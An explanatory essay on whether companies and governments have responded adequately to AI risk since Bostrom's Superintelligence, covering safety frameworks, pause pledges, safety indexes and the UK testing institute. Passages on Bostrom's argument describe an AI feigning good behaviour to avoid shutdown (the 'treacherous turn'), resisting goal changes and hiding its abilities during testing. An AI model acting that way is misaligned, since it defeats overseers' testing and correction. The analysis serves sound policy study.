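# Have institutions responded adequately to AI risk since Superintelligence?

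## What Superintelligence asked for and how to judge the response

Advanced AI risk is the risk of very large or irreversible harm from highly capable artificial intelligence. The harm could come from misuse, when people use an AI system for destructive ends, or from loss of control, when AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. A few mathematicians and computer scientists were writing about loss of control by the 1960s, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a much wider public. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that people might one day build machines far more capable than themselves, that such machines could escape human control, and that work on controlling them had to start before they existed.

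Companies, governments and international bodies have since responded with written policies, laws, testing institutes and summits. Whether this response is adequate depends on what the problem requires, which depends on how much of Bostrom's argument is right.

### The argument

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) noted in a critical lecture that Bostrom conceded this definition is loose.

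One route to such a machine is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, in a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities can design a better machine than people can, which can then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom adopted the idea but gave no date for it. He thought superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive this century, but said that nobody knew.

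Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent machine could do harm begins with what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its ultimate goal, so a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. He had already written in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Developers give a system its goal, and they may get it slightly wrong. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and Bostrom's examples are meant to show how easily it fails.

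Suppose a factory AI has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips and cares only about the probability that it has succeeded. Because it reasons with probabilities, it never becomes wholly certain that it has counted correctly. It can raise its probability of success a little by recounting the clips, inspecting them again or building more computers to check its own reasoning. It therefore carries on, and it consumes matter and energy that people need because its goal gives no weight to what they want. It might understand what its designers meant, but they built it to pursue what they wrote down. Bostrom added that systems with very different goals would share intermediate reasons to stay in operation, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources.

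Engineers normally build a weak version, see what goes wrong and repair it. Bostrom thought this approach could fail with AI. While a system is weak, behaving well is its best way to avoid being shut down, whatever its goals are. Once nobody can stop it, it no longer has that reason to behave well. He called this change a "treacherous turn", and it makes good test results weaker evidence of safety than they seem. People would also not get a second attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent them from replacing it, which is why he wrote that the number of such failures that will ever occur is "either zero or one".

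Much of this argument depends on how quickly AI capability grows. If one system pulls far ahead of all others within days or weeks, control has to work the first time. If capability grows over years, across many systems, institutions can learn from smaller failures. Bostrom allowed for both cases and took the fast one seriously. Critics have found this part of the book the weakest. A sceptical retrospective in Quillette (2024) said his imagination ran wild once he reached machines colonising galaxies, and Wilks objected that he declared AI dangerous without diagnosing in detail how it works. These objections do less to weaken the last step of the argument, which concerns the people building the machines.

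Bostrom set out a simple model of several teams competing to be first. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (a perfectly safe system). Precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest value of μc − s wins, where μ measures how much capability matters relative to safety, and the world gets the level of safety the winner chose. When all the teams are equally capable, the least careful team wins. Each team then has a reason to take fewer precautions than the others, and in the only Nash equilibrium (an outcome where no team gains by changing course alone), every team takes no precautions. Large differences in capability weaken this effect, and so does giving each team a stake in the others' success. Adding more teams makes it worse. Better information about who is ahead also makes it worse, because teams that know they are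 close take extra risks.

The result of zero safety holds only in the simplest case. *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on the book, fairly points out that a team gains nothing by winning a ruined world, so it will often accept a lower chance of winning in return for a world worth having. On that view, competition yields less safety than people would want, but usually more than none. In comments included in the same post, the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that safety and capability trade off so neatly in practice. Customers may reward careful companies, and a system that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful at all. These objections lower the expected damage from a race, but teams still have an incentive to cut corners when a rival is close.

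### What Bostrom asked institutions to do

Bostrom addressed his last two chapters mainly to researchers, donors and AI projects. He gives no long list of demands on governments, and his closing advice names no regulator and proposes no testing regime.

Bostrom asked for technical work on the control problem, but warned that some of it would also make AI more capable and so bring the danger closer. He said researchers should spread whatever good practice existed, state a commitment to safety right away, and promise to do more if superintelligence began to look imminent. He had modest hopes for such statements ("pious words are not sufficient") but thought that regularly talking about safety might in time change how researchers thought.

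Under Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, societies should slow dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speed up those that protect against such threats. The standard objection is that this is futile because somebody will build whatever can be built. Bostrom answered that even if every possible technology eventually arrives, it matters when it arrives, who builds it and in what circumstances, and that funding decisions affect all of these. He also noted that scientists rarely use the futility argument against increases in their own budgets. Applied to AI, the principle favours superintelligence arriving later, as long as people use the extra time to work on control.

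Bostrom's remedy for the race was collaboration. Companies could merge or invest in each other, and states could join in one international project, though he thought the secrecy such a project would need might be nearly unattainable. He saw a reason to agree early on sharing the gains: everyone has a selfish interest in such an agreement while nobody knows who will get there first, but once a frontrunner emerges, it has less and less reason to sign. Since formal agreements looked premature in 2014, he proposed starting with a norm, the common good principle, which holds that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and widely shared ideals. A company could give this some substance through a "windfall clause", a promise to distribute to everyone any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise costs almost nothing while the threshold seems out of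 reach.

The two aims Bostrom ranked highest are the least concrete. One was strategic analysis, the search for considerations that could reverse a plan, such as a reason to think an apparently helpful measure would do harm. The other was building capacity, meaning a body of donors, researchers and projects that take the problem seriously and can shift their effort as understanding improves. He chose these aims because they seemed useful in almost any future and because a small extra investment in them would achieve a lot. They made sense for a field of a few dozen people, but they give little guidance to a finance minister.

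Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, came closer to what governments would need. They did not argue for one political philosophy. They asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change the weight that people of any politics give to a particular aim, and they sorted the answers under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Under efficiency they listed four aims:

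- Expeditious progress, so that safe superintelligence does arrive and people now alive share in the benefits.
- AI safety, meaning techniques that keep a system to its intended behaviour without excessive cost or delay, and conditions that encourage developers to use them.
- Conditional stabilisation, meaning that if only drastic measures could avert a catastrophic failure of coordination, somebody is able to take them in time. Their examples include intensive global surveillance and the strict suppression of dangerous knowledge.
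- Non-turbulence, so that political systems keep their footing. They worried both about bad rules that legislators rush through and about good rules that fall behind events.

The first aim is in tension with the other three, and a government in a hurry could cite it as justification. They defended the allocation aim on grounds of fairness. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI bears a share of the risk when somebody else builds a superintelligence, so they argued that she should also get a share of the gains. They left the design of actual policies to later work.

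### The starting point in 2014

Little existed to support any of this when the book came out. A profile of Bostrom on the Oxford Martin School's website describes a "small but growing" network of institutes that studied threats to human survival and names four: Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute at MIT and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Bostrom's institute began in 2005 with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million to the university, according to the profile *The misfit prodigy*. Bostrom reported that most of the best ideas about control were less than ten years old, and that several had appeared while he was writing the book. No AI company had published a policy on dangerous capabilities, and no government had a body that tested AI models for them. General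 laws on products, data and liability applied to AI, but legislators had written hardly any of them with AI in mind.

The book's influence is visible in the wording of later documents in a few places, but that is not enough to credit it with everything that followed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, which researchers drew up in 2017, includes a principle that matches Bostrom's common good principle almost phrase for phrase and adds that no single state or organisation should be the beneficiary. An impact case study in the 2021 REF, the official British assessment of university research, lists the book among the research behind its claims, though universities submit such studies to show their work in a good light.

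Beyond that, the influence of Superintelligence is hard to separate from other causes. The ideas were older than the book. Bostrom notes that I. J. Good was calling for an association to deal with the dangers as early as 1970. Some of the people who would later run AI companies were also already part of the conversation. The acknowledgements thank Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who went on to co-found OpenAI. Then, in November 2022, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Capable models spread quickly to the public and to competing firms, which gave politicians reasons to act that had nothing to do with the book. Most government action on advanced AI came after ChatGPT's release. The book probably shaped what some officials and executives were afraid of, but no one knows how much they would have done without it.

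### Four meanings of "adequate"

People who disagree about whether institutions have responded adequately are often applying different standards. At least four are in use.

The easiest is whether things are better than in 2014. Since there was almost nothing then, nearly any action passes.

A response can also be better than feared, depending on which fear is the baseline. One baseline is the race model's worst case, in which nobody spends anything on safety. Another is Bostrom's account of how a society might talk itself into disaster. In that scenario, industries with a great deal at stake press ahead, researchers have built careers on the work, and everyone performs "some safety rituals" that slow nothing down. Final approval comes after a system behaves well in a careful test. An institution does better than that scenario if its precautions ever get in the way of something its leaders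 wanted to do.

Another test is whether the effort is proportionate to the expected harm, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. The Future of Life Institute list adopts this standard when it calls for mitigation efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". Informed people disagree enormously about the probability, so some will consider a budget lavish that others consider negligible.

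The strictest standard is sufficiency, or whether the measures will prevent disaster. If Bostrom was right that there is only one chance, this is the standard that ultimately matters. But sufficiency is nearly impossible to verify in advance. We would expect a decade without catastrophe both if the safeguards were good and if nobody had yet built anything dangerous enough to test them.

The same measure can pass the first standard and fail the last. Imagine an institute of a hundred people who examine each new frontier model (an AI model at or near the highest general capability at the time) for a month before release but cannot stop the release. Nothing like it existed in 2014, so it passes the first standard. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that developers repair enough of the faults it finds to cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9%. With eight billion people alive, that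 one percentage point is worth 80 million lives in expectation, a benefit that far exceeds the institute's cost. But a 9% chance of extinction remains, so the institute clearly fails the standard of sufficiency. The response also fails the standard of proportion, because if a hundred people can do that much good, a government that stops at a hundred is spending far too little.

### Five questions

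Statutes and company policies don't directly show whether any of the four standards has been met, but five narrower questions can be answered from the record. Each relates to a point in the argument above.

1. Who has a duty to act? Bostrom expected the common good principle to begin as a voluntary commitment and to pass later into law and treaty, in the form of specific requirements that others could verify. Existing duties lie at various points along that road. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. It may include a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not in place. Both bind only the company that made them, and the company can rewrite them. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, puts extra legal duties on the providers of any "general-purpose AI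 model with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models.

2. Can anyone enforce the duty? In a race, one developer's promise to be careful does little good unless its rivals face the same constraint. Enforcement takes somebody who can detect a breach and somebody who can make it costly. An independent audit, a check of a developer's safety practices by an outside body that does not answer to the developer, supplies only the detection. In the United States an enforceable duty can also disappear through preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law.

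3. Did it come in time? There are two deadlines here. Safeguards have to be in place before the capability they guard against, and nobody knows that date. When Bostrom and colleagues wrote, they could cite surveys in which most machine-learning researchers thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, which seemed to leave decades. The other deadline falls when the likely winners become known. A speaker whom the Future of Life Institute quotes on the common good principle saw its main value in getting the expectation established before anyone has "a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it".

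4. What resources stand behind it? Money is part of this, along with skilled staff, computing power and access to the models themselves. Bostrom and colleagues proposed judging any path of AI development by how much "quality-adjusted effort" goes into safety along the way. The adjustment matters, because a large budget that buys the wrong people or comes without access to the models buys very little.

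5. Did it change anyone's behaviour? Bostrom imagined a project that has spent years and millions of dollars on a promising system and then learns that a different design would be somewhat safer. Its leaders can abandon the work, or they can find reasons to doubt the news. Evidence of changed behaviour looks like the first choice: a release that a company delayed, a training run that it stopped, a product that it withdrew at a cost to itself. Even then one has to ask whether the company would have done the same anyway, for commercial reasons or out of fear of bad publicity, and the public record seldom settles that.

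## Company safety promises, from OpenAI's founding to the weakened pause pledges

Two of the companies closest to building the superintelligence Bostrom described said they were founded partly for the sake of safety. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and said it could put humanity's benefit first because it didn't need to earn a return. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that took safety more seriously. Both companies made public promises about their conduct and adopted unusual legal structures to stop investors from pushing them to break those promises.

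### Who controls the companies

OpenAI's original safeguard was that it had no shareholders. It gave this up because training large models costs more than charity could supply. Donors had pledged $1 billion but, by OpenAI's later account, gave about $130 million. In 2019 the non-profit set up a subsidiary that could take outside investment, and it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. Profits above the cap would go to the non-profit, an arrangement similar to Bostrom's windfall clause. The non-profit's directors controlled the subsidiary and owed their duty to the non-profit's mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity.

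In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI decides which projects are careful enough and close enough to qualify, and it has not yet stopped competing with any project under this promise.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need investors' consent. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

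The evidence is mixed on whether financial interests overrode safety concerns in this episode, as many people believe. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. On either account, directors with full legal authority over the company could not enforce a decision that its staff and its main supplier of computing power opposed.

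In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent systems. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and removed the profit caps. The non-profit took a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's, and kept the right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, let the change go ahead only after OpenAI agreed to conditions. Under these, directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and a safety committee of the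 non-profit can halt the release of a model. The conditions are firmer than anything in the charter because a public official can enforce them. But the non-profit and the company had almost the same directors when the deal closed, which weakens the non-profit's oversight of the company.

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose a growing share of its directors, rising to a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement. The trustees also have limited power over Anthropic's safety promises. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, which cannot veto them. However, the trust must approve a decision to go ahead with a risky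 model if the company's case rests largely on the risks that rivals are creating anyway. Neither the trust nor the board has faced a test like OpenAI's, and the money at stake has grown. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put the company's value at $2 trillion on 19 November 2026, its first day on the stock market, and about $1.3 trillion soon afterwards.

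### Whether these companies sped up the race

In Bostrom's race model, each extra team makes the others less careful, which suggests that people who feared the race should have hesitated before entering it. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and drew much of the technology industry into competition. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over how it was handling AI risk, and their new company became another competitor.

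Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that the risk depends on how developers train their models, how well they can inspect them and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He also argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, so careful people who stay out leave the work to others. Anthropic gave a practical reason for taking part when it announced its safety policy in 2023, writing that it needed to work with the most capable models to find new ways of making them safer.

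Amodei also claims that good practice spreads by competition, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but doubts that the benefit outweighs the harm. To set an example from the front, he argues, Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence too, which pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to behave better. If even the best practice in the industry falls far short of what is needed, the extra speed does more harm than the better behaviour does good. Mowshowitz also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set a good example from second place.

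The history supports parts of both cases. Anthropic says that it had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in mid-2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI started one that November by releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic's restraint achieved little because OpenAI, another safety-minded company, did not share it. Google had its own chatbots and might have waited longer to release them, so OpenAI probably brought the race forward, though nobody can say by how much.

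The best evidence for the reply comes from 2023 onwards. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic (2026) takes some of the credit, pointing out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months and that some companies copied its filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Some of this might have happened without Anthropic, since governments were also pressing for such policies. The value of the frameworks depends on what they oblige a company to do.

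### How a safety framework works

Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy on an idea from ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It covers only catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which is for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much risk.

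A capability threshold separates each level from the next. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with access to search engines and textbooks. It also reaches level 3 if it succeeds at half of the tasks in a test of whether it could copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic counts an ability even if somebody would have to retrain the model to bring it out, as long as the retraining costs less than 1% of the original training cost, an amount a thief could easily afford.

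Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute (roughly, the computing power it would have taken to train the model without better techniques) grew fourfold. It wanted the tests to trigger early, at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger begins. A model that passed the trigger point just after one round of tests would have at most four times that effective compute by the next round, still short of six times. This margin disappears if the tests miss an ability the model has, and Anthropic conceded that nobody can yet put a firm upper limit on what a model can do. It also warned that a misaligned level 4 model might hide its abilities during testing, an example of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

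Each level has its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone inside or outside the company used the model, world-class experts had to spend dozens of hours on each danger trying to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, and fail.

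The pause pledge applied when a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too sensitive, it could write a new test, amend the policy and carry on. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the safeguards existed. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. The one exception was an extreme emergency in which a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it.

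Anthropic's policy was far more specific than anything Bostrom had asked of companies. It also answered his worry about leaders who find reasons to doubt bad news, because Anthropic chose its response before it knew the test results. But Anthropic wrote the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy with its board's approval, and the policy gave no outsider the power to make the company stop.

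### From the White House to Seoul

Two months before Anthropic published its policy, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Another nine joined over the following year. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protect the weights of unreleased models, publish what their models can do and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The commitments contained no capability thresholds, no duty to pause and no penalty for doing nothing. Anthropic noted that they overlapped heavily with the measures it already required for its level 2 models.

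In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores measure disclosure, and companies have good reasons not to reveal how they protect their weights, a company that scored zero may still have good security. But rivals and governments had no way to tell whether it had kept its word.

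The commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went much further. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. One company had made this pledge alone eight months earlier, and it was now, at least on paper, an international norm.

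Twelve companies had published frameworks by 2025, including some that were not original signatories. More than a year after the deadline, two signatories, Mistral of France and Zhipu (now Z.ai) of China, had still not done what they promised. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that each publish a full framework. Neither company faced a penalty, because the Seoul commitments have no enforcement mechanism.

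### What the twelve frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared these twelve documents with how older industries manage danger. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI or did during the study, drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored every framework on every criterion, making 780 judgements, and published a quotation and a reason for each.

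Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. A company cannot easily say that a measure is impractical when a competitor has already committed to it, so the gap between 18% and 54% is mostly a matter of choice. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision, where the best available practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. On analysing risk, even the best practices reached only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

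Some of the gaps concern the risks that Bostrom wrote about. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. None reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. On loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do and few existing safeguards. Seven of the twelve gave internal auditors no role. Many frameworks said that the company "may consider" a pause but did not make clear who could order one.

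A low score does not prove that a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their standard came from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and a different standard would give different percentages. AI risk management is also young, while aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. The comparison between companies depends less on the choice of standard, and so does the finding that some companies had already weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without clearly justifying the change.

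### Anthropic drops the pause pledge

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its pause pledge perhaps the most notable part of its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

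Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted by Futurism. This is the race problem from Bostrom's model, and Anthropic knew about it when it made the pledge. It had hoped that once a model crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too.

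In Anthropic's account, that hope failed because the warning signs were ambiguous and few people in power were paying attention. Its models began passing most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Meanwhile the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for higher levels also looked unattainable for a single company. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

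Williams and Freund report another argument, perhaps the best one. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered enormous costs or a pause. That gave the company a reason not to admit it, but a safety policy should not reward a developer for finding its own model harmless.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of document. A Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months, gives its overall assessment of the danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it went ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic does not regard as binding but will publicly grade itself on. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met one goal in October, about three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological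 weapons. It also kept the level 3 safeguards it had switched on in May 2025.

Anthropic's 2026 policy still includes some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match them and delay if it must. If rivals are close behind and careless, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Bostrom's model predicts that the pressure to cut corners is greatest in this last case, so the policy lacks a commitment to delay when it would matter most.

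Critics' main objection was that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers thought so, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the revision, argues in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the pledge was always conditional. In 2024 Anthropic had already widened the emergency exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Karnofsky concedes, however, that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and that the company bears responsibility for that impression. A critic who replied to the LessWrong copy of the post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in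 just that way.

The defence is correct about the text but does little for Anthropic's credibility. If the pledge never bound the company in a close race, employees who called it binding gave false reassurance, and anyone who joined, invested in or regulated Anthropic on that understanding was mistaken about what the company would do.

Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic probably would not have paused anyway, and that honesty about this was better than a promise it would not keep. They still saw losses, because an actual pause would have been a credible signal to governments that the danger was serious, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable will not have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. They also doubted the new checks, since Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.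 An outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and somebody at the top of the company, its board or its trust decides that the public version leaves out too much. They argued that if only regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

The pledge had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because it had to comply with the pledge, and it did deploy them. Anthropic may also pause without a pledge. In November 2026 it held back the general release of new advanced models, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that its shares rose on the news. Without a pledge, though, competitors deciding whether to slow down have no assurance that Anthropic will pause again.

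### The Future of Life Institute's grades

OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own.

The institute publishes its index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts used public documents, company disclosures and a questionnaire, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall scores and those for two of the six areas, on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.

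| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers how a company plans to keep control of systems much more capable than today's, so it is the column closest to Bostrom's concern. The institute says in its summary that no company exceeds C- in this area, which is true, but the highest grade on its scorecard is D+. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, in December 2025, four had lower overall grades and only Meta had a higher one. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C means little, because its score is 0.02 below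 the boundary.

The institute is not a neutral examiner. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), its press release for the December edition, promotes a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. In early 2026 the institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Several reviewers share its worries, and two founded campaigning organisations. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, commented that companies now plan to release systems even if they are demonstrably unsafe. This goes further than Anthropic's policy, which leaves room for such a release but does not announce one. Reviewers less worried about catastrophe might have given higher grades. The ranking is harder to dismiss than the grades, because Stelling and colleagues also put Anthropic first using a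 different method.

Missing information may have lowered some grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, four of the five lowest-scoring companies, did not answer the questionnaire.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights. It argued that its customers can add whatever controls they need and that outsiders can inspect an open model, whereas a closed company decides in private what is safe for everyone else. The point about inspection is a good one, but customers can also remove controls, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a model with dangerous abilities might never pass its safety tests if anyone could download the weights. Z.ai and Alibaba also publish weights, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Openness doesn't explain Mistral's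 F for safety frameworks either, because any developer can write one, and Mistral promised in Seoul that it would.

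## Government institutes that test AI models

Under the safety frameworks, each company tests its own models and judges the results. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have each set up a public body that tests models for the government. Neither body can stop a release or make a developer hand over a model.

### The British institute

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces Britain's AI Safety Institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was improving faster than even they had expected. Sunak announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit, so the heads of the companies it would test had helped persuade him that it was needed.

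The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave three reasons for the state to test AI models itself. Developers' safety research followed no common standard. Tests that bear on national security require secret knowledge that companies do not have, for example about weapons. Ministers also needed to understand the technology better before they could regulate it well.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus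 on bias in AI* that this could leave a range of harms unaddressed. The change matters less for the risks Bostrom wrote about, because the institute still studies whether models can carry out AI research, copy themselves and evade human control.

The institute has grown quickly. Its *Fourth progress report*, from spring 2024, counted just over 30 technical researchers. It now has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Its leaders include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. Staff below that level earn at most £145,000. According to The New York Times, many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies.

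In January 2025 the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). By November 2026 the government still had not done so. The stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the promised law might not have let it compel them to cooperate.

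### The American centre

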